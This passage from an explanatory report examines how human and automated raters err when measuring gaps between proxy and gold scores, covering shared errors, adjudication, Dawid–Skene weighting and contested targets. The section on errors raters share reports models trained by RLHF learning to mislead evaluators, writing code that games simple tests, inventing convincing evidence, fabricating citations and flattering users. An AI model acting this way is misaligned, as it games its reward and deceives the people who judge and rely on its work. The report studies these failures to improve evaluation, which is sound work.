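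The fixed set must also include borderline answers, since a change in standards hardly affects verdicts on clear ones. It can still miss a change that affects only new kinds of answers. If physicians have learned to distrust a confident style that the early checkpoint never used, their verdicts on old answers will stay the same. A change in medical guidelines raises a different problem, because it may also change the correct verdict on an old answer.

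Regular training can keep raters scoring similarly. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) analyzed ratings of recorded mathematics lessons by 63 raters who had passed certification exams and attended calibration meetings every two weeks. But such meetings can't show whether the whole group's standards have shifted, because raters still agree if their standards all shift in the same way.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how a developer can handle a change in an automated judge's standards. The judge was a language model that searched the web to check whether cited works existed. During the study, the searches became less reliable, and the judge began to mark real works as fabricated. Naboulsi had the judge recheck some citations to measure how often its verdicts had been wrong, and tested whether the problem affected some experimental conditions more than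 others, which could have created a false difference between them.

### Errors that raters share

Adding physicians reduces leniency error, because some are strict and others generous, but it doesn't reduce an error they all make. Suppose that 9 of every 100 answers at the later checkpoint contain a plausible omission that every physician misses, so the physicians pass 65% of the answers when only 56% are acceptable. If they missed nothing at the earlier checkpoint, the true drift is 20 points, but every physician would report 11.

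Whether missing an omission counts as a rater error depends on the target. If the gold judgment is the average verdict of physicians reading at normal speed, it already reflects the omissions they miss. Missing them is an error only if the target is something else, such as the verdict physicians would reach with more time or a fact that someone can check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a proxy built from human ratings. This training can increase the errors raters share, because a proxy that imitates their ratings also rewards what misleads them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a second model wrote code. Both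 models had 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models, one that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people usually checked code with a few simple tests, so the proxy rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The students could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

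| Task and proxy | Change in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that the model had become better at programming. Having them rate more programs would only have given a more precise estimate of the 14-point rise.

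Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. A lack of effort can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

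Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. When these models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed proxies were responsible rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study used small models that are now old, and its evaluators were not physicians and had only a few minutes per item. It did not test whether raters with more expertise or time would have noticed the errors. Still, Wen and colleagues warn that a developer's own spot checks can fail in the same way.

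Later studies find related patterns with other kinds of evaluators. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%, and misleading language became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

Naboulsi tested an evaluator that never checks sources. Across 900 questions in law, science and medicine, training after the base stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. A preference model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that rewards of this kind cause the fabrication, because the models may be following the instruction to give sources. For a spot check,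 the cause matters less than the evaluator's failure to check sources, because physicians who don't look up references can all be impressed by the same invented one.

Raters may also share a preference for answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

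#### Why high agreement doesn't help

A shared error, such as one from an outdated guideline that every physician has learned, lowers the disagreement rate. In the example with the missed omission, physicians would all agree on the answers they got wrong.

The same problem can make an automated rater look better than people. Hardy trained language models on human ratings of mathematics teaching. The models' ratings of the quality of teachers' explanations had a correlation of 0.46 with a human rater's, compared with only 0.27 between two human raters. Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in ratings, excluding differences in raters' overall strictness, reflected lasting differences between teachers. It was only 15% for human raters and approximately zero for the models. Despite their higher agreement with human raters, the models provided almost no information about which teachers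 explained things well. Further tests that allowed for unreliable labels found racial biases in both human and model ratings, which the usual agreement measures had hidden.

To find errors the physicians share, a company needs some answers whose correct verdict it knows independently of their ratings. It could plant answers with a known omission and count how many the physicians pass, or have someone look up every reference in a small sample of answers. Both methods reveal only the kinds of errors that someone has thought to look for.

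### When an automated metric beats a few human raters

If human raters are noisy and sometimes share errors, an automated score might do better. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) compares the two as ways to decide which of two text-generating systems is better. It assumes that human ratings, though they vary a lot, are right on average. Automated metrics vary little but may be wrong on average.

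If the true difference between two systems is δ, and a method measures it with bias b and a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, then

chance of choosing the worse system = Φ(−(δ + b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose a later checkpoint is 2 points better than an earlier one. With 400 independent physician ratings of each and no bias, σ is about 3.0 points at HealthBench's variances, and the physicians choose the wrong checkpoint 25% of the time. An automated grader that scores hundreds of thousands of answers has a σ near zero. If it underrates the later checkpoint by 1 point, it always chooses correctly, and if it underrates it by 3 points, it is always wrong.

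Wei and Jia applied this reasoning to 1,324 pairs of translation systems from annual competitions between 2016 and 2019. The human evaluations had used at least 1,300 judgments per system. Wei and Jia resampled the data to separate each metric's bias from the noise in the human ratings. BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference translation using a language model's representation of the words, ranked 8.6% of pairs wrongly because of its bias. The full human evaluation ranked 4.7% wrongly because of its variance. The human error rate rises with fewer judgments, and at about 600 per system it matched BERTScore's.

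They also calculated that a perfectly consistent rater would match BERTScore with about 300 judgments per system, but would need at least 10,000 to detect a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale with about 90% accuracy. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart. The metrics did much worse on summaries, where bias made even the best ones rank about 29% of pairs wrongly.

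*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) examined one popular metric for each of four tasks, including chatbots and translation. The metrics gave the same result as human evaluation in only about half of the comparisons between systems. In about 30%, the metric showed a significant difference where human evaluation showed none. Some of these differences may be real, because Wei and Jia found that a metric's low variance often lets it detect differences that people miss. Low variance does not as easily explain the 10% to 20% of comparisons in which the metric scored one system significantly higher but people significantly preferred the other.

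Deriu and colleagues then combined the metric with human ratings, which they used to estimate how often the metric was wrong. This method needed about half as many human ratings as a full human evaluation and gave the same result in 95% of cases. However, it treats the human ratings as the truth.

Wei and Jia also depend on human ratings being right on average, though they acknowledge that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently. If the raters are biased, more ratings can make the decision worse. Suppose physicians underrate the better checkpoint in the example by 3 points because they dislike its style. With 400 ratings per checkpoint, they choose the wrong one 63% of the time, and with 40,000, more than 99.9% of the time. Saying that a metric is worth 600 human judgments also becomes misleading, because that figure measures how well the metric reproduces the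 raters' average opinion. A metric that shares their bias will look better than one that doesn't. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human verdicts correlated more strongly with the proxy (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

Another reason not to apply the translation result to the proxy used in training is that the policy is rewarded for exploiting the proxy's errors, so the bias in the comparison can grow from one checkpoint to the next. By contrast, the systems Wei and Jia studied competed before BERTScore was in common use, so few of their developers could have optimized for it.

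#### Model judges also disagree with themselves

Language models used as judges are less consistent than older metrics, which give the same text the same score every time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same items three times with the same instructions and settings. When the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations, their agreement with themselves (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79.

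This inconsistency mostly averages out over many items. On the summary task, the judges' accuracy (averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries) had a standard deviation across runs of only 0.3 to 2.1 points, although many individual verdicts changed. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random sampling, so that each judge gave one fixed verdict per item. All three judges were then slightly less accurate than in an average run with sampling, because a perfectly consistent judge also repeats its mistakes.

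## What does adjudication add, and what can it hide?

*Adjudication* is any procedure that turns physicians' conflicting verdicts on an answer into a single final label. A company can count votes, ask a senior physician to decide the split cases, have physicians discuss them, or use a statistical model to weight each physician's verdicts. These methods can make individual labels more accurate, but they help less with estimating an average gap, and they can hide both wrong labels and real disagreement.

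### Counting votes and sending splits to a third rater

Suppose each physician is wrong about 20% of answers, independently of the others. The majority of three physicians is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A majority vote of three therefore lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a majority vote of five lowers it to 5.8%.

The company can use fewer ratings by starting with two physicians and calling in a third only when they disagree. If each physician is wrong 20% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of answers, so this takes an average of 2.32 ratings per answer instead of 3. If the third physician is no better than the others, the final error rate is still 10.4%, because a third vote can't change the majority when the first two agree. If the third is a senior physician who is wrong only 5% of the time, the final error rate falls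 to 5.6%, slightly below that of five ordinary physicians.

The senior physician never sees the answers on which the first two agreed. Both are right about 64% of answers and both are wrong about 4%, so 4/68 = 5.9% of the agreed labels are wrong and stay uncorrected. At HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5%, the same calculation gives 2.2% of agreed labels.

The real share of agreed labels that are wrong could be much higher, because physicians tend to make mistakes on the same difficult answers. Suppose each physician is wrong 60% of the time on a fifth of the answers and 10% of the time on the rest, an average of 20%. Two physicians then disagree on only 24% of answers, but 10.5% of the labels they agree on are wrong. A majority of three is wrong 15.2% of the time, and a majority of five 14.3%. With a very large panel, the error rate returns to 20%, because the majority is wrong about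 every difficult answer.

Majority voting removes fewer errors when judges tend to make the same mistakes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The best three were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong about 3% of the time, but voting improved on the best single judge by only about one percentage point.

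### Discussion to consensus

To get reliable human labels for testing those judges, Sun and colleagues used one of the more thorough adjudication procedures in recent AI research. Three annotators independently reviewed the complete record of each task, including every screenshot and action, and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. A unanimous verdict was final. Otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the record together and discussed it until they reached a decision.

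| Stage | Task records |
|---|---|
| Labeled by three annotators | 1,128 |
| Unanimous | 846 (75%) |
| Sent to senior reviewers | 282 (25%) |
| Discarded for quality problems | 109 |
| Kept with a final label | 1,019 |

The team later re-examined 373 of the records while assembling a harder version of the test, and corrected 18 labels. In the original procedure, either three annotators had agreed on each wrong label or two senior reviewers had settled on it. The whole process took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per record.

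*Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018) compares voting with discussion more directly, using photographs of the retina that doctors graded for damage caused by diabetes. Measured against the consensus that retinal specialists reached through discussion, the majority vote of general ophthalmologists detected 83.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other images.

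The two methods gave different grades to 193 images. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Discussion is well suited to correcting this kind of error, because a grader who notices a bulge can point it out to the others, whereas in a vote that grader might be outnumbered. However, the specialists also knew more about retinas than the ophthalmologists, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from expertise.

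### Weighting raters with the Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts every physician equally, even if one of them is much less reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without knowing any correct answers. It alternates between estimating the correct labels from the raters' reliability and estimating their reliability from those labels.

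Suppose physicians A, B and C judge ten answers:

| Answers | A | B | C | Majority | Probability acceptable, first round | Probability acceptable, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4–5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 6–7 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 8–9 | fail | fail | pass | fail | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.73 | 0.56 |

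The algorithm can start from the majority vote, which makes six answers acceptable and four unacceptable. It then compares each physician's ratings with these provisional labels. A passed five of the six acceptable answers and failed all four unacceptable ones. B matched every label. C passed four of the six acceptable answers and failed two of the four unacceptable ones.

Taking these results literally would mean that B never makes mistakes, and the algorithm would then follow B on every answer forever. To prevent this, one can add an imaginary case to each count, so that B's six out of six becomes seven out of eight. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, smooth their estimates in a similar way. The estimates are then:

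| Physician | Chance of passing an acceptable answer | Chance of failing an unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.625 | 0.50 |

With the same smoothing, the estimated share of acceptable answers is 7/12, or 0.583.

The algorithm next uses Bayes' rule to reconsider each answer. A failed answer 10, while B and C passed it. The probability that an answer is acceptable and receives these three verdicts is

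0.583 × 0.25 × 0.875 × 0.625 = 0.080

and the probability that it is unacceptable and receives them is

0.417 × 0.83 × 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.029

Answer 10 is therefore acceptable with probability 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.029) = 0.73. Answers 6 and 7 also received two passes and one fail, but each is acceptable with probability 0.96 because the fail came from C, whose verdicts carry little information.

These probabilities replace the provisional labels. When the algorithm estimates the physicians' reliability again, it counts answer 10 as 0.73 of an acceptable answer and 0.27 of an unacceptable one. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Answers 6 and 7 end at 0.91, and answer 10 ends at 0.56, only slightly above even.

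The algorithm requires no extra work from physicians, but it needs several ratings of the same answers. If only two physicians rate each answer, as in most HealthBench cases, a disagreement does not show which of them was wrong. The algorithm also measures reliability only by agreement with the other raters. If A is the only physician who has read a new guideline, A will disagree with B and C on the affected answers, and the algorithm will treat A as unreliable. As Bonagiri and colleagues note, the algorithm assumes that raters' errors are independent given the correct label. This assumption fails if the raters share biases or training.

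### How much the method changes scores and rankings

Bonagiri and colleagues compare majority vote with Dawid–Skene and with their own variant, STABLEVAL. STABLEVAL estimates reliability much as Dawid–Skene does, but keeps the final probabilities rather than turning them into yes-or-no labels. In the example, majority vote and Dawid–Skene both accept six of the ten answers, a pass rate of 60%. STABLEVAL would average the probabilities, which gives 55%.

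They mainly claim that majority vote makes rankings of AI systems unstable, because changing the raters can change the order. Their results support this less strongly than their abstract suggests. In simulations where 40% of raters were adversarial, the typical error in a system's score was about 9 points with majority vote, 7 with STABLEVAL and 6 with Dawid–Skene, but majority vote's ranking accuracy was still 98.8%. In their standard simulation with three ratings per output, STABLEVAL's scores were slightly less accurate than majority vote's.

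On real ratings, the benefit depended on the data. Disagreement was highest on MT-Bench, where 65 annotators compared answers from six language models and pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time. Removing some annotators changed STABLEVAL's rankings less than majority vote's, but with all annotators included, both methods ranked the models in the same order. On two other datasets, each with only two systems, every method gave perfectly stable rankings. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two raters, five of the six systems changed rank between the methods, and STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote.

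For a company measuring a proxy–gold gap, the scores matter more than the rankings. On MT-Bench, switching from majority vote to STABLEVAL raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 points. If these had been the gold scores compared with a proxy, the gap would have fallen by the same amounts without any change in the outputs, ratings or proxy scores.

Differences between models changed too. Claude v1 led Vicuna 13B by 27 points with majority vote but by 16 with STABLEVAL. The correct scores for these answers are unknown, so we can't tell which figure is more accurate. A company that changes its aggregation method between checkpoints could mistake the resulting change in scores for drift. Keeping the individual ratings would let it recalculate the earlier scores with the new method.

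### What a single final label hides

A final label does not show whether everyone agreed on it or a senior physician overruled two colleagues. The senior physician's leniency also affects every contested answer. Suppose physicians split on 22.5% of answers, and the senior physician passes 70% of these, while colleagues would pass half on average. This raises the overall pass rate by 4.5 points, and rating more answers will not remove the error. If the share of splits later grows to 30%, the error grows to 6 points, which creates a false improvement of 1.5 points.

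In a discussion, a junior physician may defer to a senior one even when the junior is right. Reviewers may also defer to earlier verdicts. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six AI models make 1,248 decisions about whether citations were relevant and supported the claims attached to them. A human reviewer then examined the models' decisions and confirmed all 870 unanimous ones. On the 378 split decisions, individual models matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on factual support.

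Unanimous cases are probably easier, so the reviewer should agree with the models more often on them. But a reviewer who sees six matching verdicts may also be less inclined to question them. If the reviewer had judged a random sample of the unanimous cases without seeing the models' verdicts, we would have better evidence of whether those labels were right.

#### The record of disagreement

If the company keeps only final labels, it can no longer calculate the disagreement rate or check whether answers have become more borderline during training. Retraining the grader on those labels can also affect its confidence. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares models trained on every individual label with models trained on majority votes. The majority-vote models tend to be overconfident because they learn how often a panel would vote for a label, and that frequency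 is closer to 0 or 1 than the chance that one rater would choose it.

In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, individual labels also benefit more from additional raters. When the assumed model of raters is correct, the variance in the direction of the learned decision boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the number of raters per item. With majority votes, it is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. If the assumed model is wrong, the variance with majority votes still falls at this slower rate, but individual labels can lose most of the benefit of additional raters. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in cleaning labels when researchers can't model the raters well, but they want datasets to include the original labels, since anyone can aggregate them later.

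#### From the average physician to the panel

Adjudication can also change what the company measures. If 70% of physicians would accept an answer, a panel of three will accept it by majority vote 78% of the time, and a panel of five 84% of the time. The majority vote estimates whether most physicians would accept an answer rather than what share would, and the difference between it and the average verdict depends on how contested the answers are.

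In the medical company's case, the drift was 11 points, because the proxy's pass rate rose by 12 points and the physicians' average verdict by only 1. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every physician would accept the same 64% of answers at the early checkpoint and reject the rest, but that at the later checkpoint 65% of physicians would accept each answer. Majority votes of three would still pass 64% of the early answers, but 72% of the later ones. The company would then measure a drift of about 4 points instead of 11.

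Discarding difficult cases also changes the target. This can suit a benchmark of automated judges, where a doubtful label is worse than a missing one. But suppose a company discards the 10% of answers its physicians find hardest to settle, and only 30% of these are acceptable, compared with 68% of the others. The company would report a pass rate of 68% when the true rate was 64%. If training makes more answers hard to settle, this error will grow.

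### When adjudication is worth its price

Estimating an average gap often doesn't require resolving split verdicts. If the target is the average verdict, and one physician passes an answer while another fails it, counting the answer as half a pass gives an unbiased estimate. Having a senior physician decide instead costs more and may introduce bias.

Even if every answer has one right verdict, single ratings still detect smaller gaps than majority votes on the same budget, and sending only the splits to a third physician narrows the difference without closing it. With 400 ratings per checkpoint, pass rates near one half and HealthBench's disagreement rate, the smallest detectable gaps are:

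| Procedure | Answers per checkpoint | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| One physician per answer | 400 | 13.4 points |
| Two physicians, with an infallible third for splits | 180 | 15.3 points |
| Two physicians, with an ordinary third for splits | 180 | 16.3 points |
| Majority vote of three physicians | 133 | 18.9 points |

The comparison treats the infallible physician as no more expensive than the others, so it is generous to adjudication.

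Finding out why experts disagreed can be more valuable than deciding who was right. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test of automated judges for AI models that handle images. Three experts, each paid $250 an hour, judged every response, and a majority vote determined whether it was correct. In early trials, all three agreed only 61% of the time. Some had marked responses wrong because of details the image could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

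The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions and explained what counted as each. The rate of unanimous judgments rose to 75% with no additional raters. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so the pairwise disagreement rate fell from 26% to about 17%. If each response has one right verdict, raters err equally in both directions, and about half the responses are correct, that drop reduces the number of ratings needed to detect a given difference by 28%. But the new instructions also changed what was being measured, because some minor errors no longer counted. A company that rewrites its instructions during training should have physicians rate the earlier answers again under the new rules.

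Leung and colleagues found a similar flaw in their instructions. Many of the 263 splits over relevance involved sources that covered the right topic but did not support the claim. The relevance criterion did not clearly distinguish relevance from factual support, so some judges failed these sources and others passed them. Adding more judges would not have resolved this ambiguity.

Adjudication can also produce a small reference set of carefully labeled answers, which a company can use to estimate the error rates that the Rogan–Gladen correction requires. The set should include contested answers. Sun and colleagues made a hard version of their test from 284 records, most of which had split the annotators, with a higher proportion of failures than in the full test. The best AI judge was right about 89.7% of all 1,019 records but only 69.7% of the hard ones, so it was right about 97% of the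 rest. A company that kept only easy answers could therefore overestimate its grader's accuracy. The company should also adjudicate a random sample of agreed answers to find wrong labels that no one disputed. If 5.9% of the agreed labels are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label.

The company can use some of the reference answers to check whether its raters are paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that questions used for such checks have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. Questions that split the reference panel are a poor choice because a careful physician could reasonably disagree with the reference answer.

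Adjudication is easiest to justify when a decision depends on one answer. If a physician reports that the model recommended a dangerous drug combination, the company may have to decide whether to stop training or withdraw the model. Random mistakes in single verdicts partly cancel out across hundreds of answers, but a mistake about this one answer has nothing to offset it. Several specialists should first judge the answer independently and then discuss any disagreement. The company should keep their original verdicts along with the final decision.

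## When is disagreement a fact about the target rather than noise?

A *contested target* is a question on which informed and careful raters still differ, so that no single verdict is correct. One example is whether an answer about a child's mild fever should send the parent to hospital tonight or advise waiting until morning. Sending everyone in catches a few serious infections early but keeps many families in a waiting room overnight. Nothing physicians could look up would settle the question, because two who agree on all the facts can still weigh those outcomes differently. Disagreement over a dangerous drug combination is different, because specialists can look up whether the two drugs interact.

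To interpret its numbers, the company has to know why physicians disagree. If the disagreement is error, the company has to correct measured changes for shrinkage. It should not make that correction if physicians really hold different views and the target is their average verdict.

### The case against a single correct label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) use examples from sentence labeling to argue that the search for one correct label rests on an outdated ideal of truth. They instead propose "crowd truth", in which researchers collect many people's labels for the same sentence and treat the spread as a measure of the range of reasonable interpretations. On this view, a 60 to 40 split among raters means the sentence is ambiguous, and the split describes it better than either label would.

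Most datasets can't reveal such splits. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) gives two reasons: too few people label each item to capture the diversity of opinion, or researchers merge the labels with a method that enforces consensus, such as majority vote. HealthBench has the first problem, since most of its cases have two graders.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, examined a task that looks more objective, judging whether one statement follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and as they varied how much context raters saw. Because it persisted with more ratings, it wasn't an accident of a small panel, but it could still come from error. If every rater independently errs on 13% of items, the hundredth rating is as likely to be wrong as the first, but only about 13 of 100 raters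 will dissent on a given item. A nearly even split among 100 raters therefore needs another explanation, such as real ambiguity or a feature of the item that misleads half of them.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty of the best models of the time did not resemble the disagreement among people, and they want evaluations to require models to capture the whole distribution of plausible human judgments. If the mismatch persists in current graders, a company can't find its contested answers by looking for those on which the grader is uncertain. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe a "perspectivist turn" in language research, in which researchers keep disagreement as a signal in both training and evaluation. They cite a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank as part of it.

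Disagreement is worth keeping if some questions have several defensible answers, though researchers must still identify those questions. Aroyo and Welty make a stronger claim that their evidence does not support, that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Whether two drugs interact, for example, does not depend on what a panel thinks.

### Disagreement that better procedures remove

Much disagreement has more ordinary causes, such as the lapses of attention, unclear guidelines, and mistakes by raters or study staff that Kraus and Kroll (2025) list in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. Researchers can generally remove this kind of disagreement by correcting the mistake or clarifying the task. Kraus and Kroll therefore reject the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid. They also oppose leaving subjective questions out, because such questions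 make up a large part of current work on generative AI.

Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by how much raters must draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Guidelines can define image classification well, although reasonable people may still disagree about an unclear image. Identifying sexist language requires raters to rely on their own experiences and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect their answers to differ.

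A single medical rubric can contain all three kinds of task. One criterion might be whether the answer gives an emergency number, another whether it asks for the information the case requires, and a third whether its tone is too blunt for a frightened parent. It therefore makes more sense to sort individual criteria than whole rubrics. Whoever sorts them can still make mistakes, because a criterion that looks factual may turn out to divide careful physicians.

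### Testing whether a split is noise

The cheapest test is to show physicians some answers a second time. Let s be the share of answers on which a physician reverses their verdict, and d the share on which two different physicians disagree. If a physician's lasting view is the only link between their two readings, inconsistency accounts for a fraction s/d of the disagreement, and lasting differences between physicians account for the rest. With d at 22.5% and s at 9%, inconsistency would explain 40% of the disagreement. A test with 200 repeated answers would put s between about 5% and 13%, so the fraction would be between 22% and 58%, even if the company knew d exactly.

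A physician who gives the same verdict twice can still be wrong, because an outdated belief will affect both verdicts. If the verdict changes, the physician may have been careless, or may find both verdicts defensible and have to pick one. Automated graders can be tested the same way, and the model judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study often reversed their verdicts.

Other tests change what the rater sees. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, in which the context doesn't show what the speaker meant, from vagueness, in which the concept isn't properly defined. The remedy for ambiguity is more context. If a question about a drug dose omits the patient's age, the company can give the age to a random half of the raters and compare disagreement rates between the two halves. A large drop would show that physicians had been imagining different patients.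 The HealthBench result on missing information makes this plausible. If the disagreement persists, the question may be contested, or the company may have supplied the wrong detail.

If raters disagree because the instructions are vague, the company can rewrite them, as Yasunaga and colleagues did when they told their experts to focus on major errors. If disagreement then drops, the raters may have misunderstood the task before, or the new instructions may have imposed an answer to a question on which they really differed.

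Pushing raters to agree can change what they measure. In a story Kraus and Kroll retell, UCLA researchers who wanted to classify television shows by violence concentrated on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A company can guard against this by also asking physicians who have not seen the detailed instructions for their overall verdicts. If these differ systematically from the verdicts of physicians who followed the instructions, the instructions have changed the target.

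Asking raters for their reasons can separate causes of disagreement that look identical in the ratings. One physician may have failed an answer because they missed its last line, which recommends seeing a doctor. Another may have failed it because they think waiting until morning is too risky for an infant. The company can point out the last line to the first physician and see whether the verdict changes. It can ask the second physician, and a colleague who passed the answer, how many infants in a thousand would come to harm by waiting. If their estimates match, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If not, they disagree about medicine, and a study might show who is right.

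Raters should write their reasons before any discussion. Even then, people sometimes reach a verdict quickly and come up with the reason afterwards. A well-argued reason may also rest on a false belief that nobody has checked.

Finally, the company can check whether the same raters end up on the same side across many answers. Random slips wouldn't produce a consistent split, so if emergency physicians regularly fail answers that family doctors pass, the difference has a lasting cause. That cause might be an error the emergency physicians all learned in training. Finding no such pattern proves less, because opinions may depend on a trait that the company never recorded.

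### The DICES safety ratings

Testing whether raters fall into camps requires many raters who have all judged the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected such ratings for the safety of conversations that people had written to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and recruited nearly equal numbers of men and women.

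Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict on the conversation was "unsafe". The team then removed 19 raters, or 15% of the panel, for signs of poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters gave 36,400 overall verdicts, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

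These verdicts are sensitive to slips because one "yes" is enough to mark a conversation unsafe. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, a harmless conversation would be marked unsafe 28% of the time. Some of the disagreement in the overall verdicts could therefore come from rare mistakes on individual questions.

Agreement within racial and ethnic groups differed, but the order depended on the measure. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular response, White raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. One possible reason is that reliability measures generally correct for chance agreement, as kappa does, while the share choosing the most popular response, like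 percent agreement, does not.

To find a division between groups, one has to check whether raters from different groups disagree more often than raters from the same group. Agreement within each group is not enough, because two nearly unanimous groups can hold the same view or opposite ones. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence perceptions of safety more than others. They also say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

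Even this panel is small for comparing groups, with 13 to 25 people in each racial or ethnic group after the removals. If raters' overall strictness has a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, a comparison of the 22 Latine and 25 White raters has a standard error of at least 4.4 points. It could then reliably detect only differences in average strictness of about 12 points or more, no matter how many conversations each rater read.

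The clearest division in the data is between experts and the public. In-house trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines, also labeled every conversation. One expert gave each label, and a pool of five verified it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Independent mistakes don't explain this well, because they would mostly cancel in a majority vote of a hundred people and would not favor one side so heavily. Either most of the crowd overlooked the same problems, in which case the crowd is wrong, or the experts applied a stricter standard, in which case the question is contested. If a company measured a proxy–gold gap on these conversations, its gold pass rate would differ by 26 points depending on which kind of rater it chose.

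### When one rater accepts both verdicts

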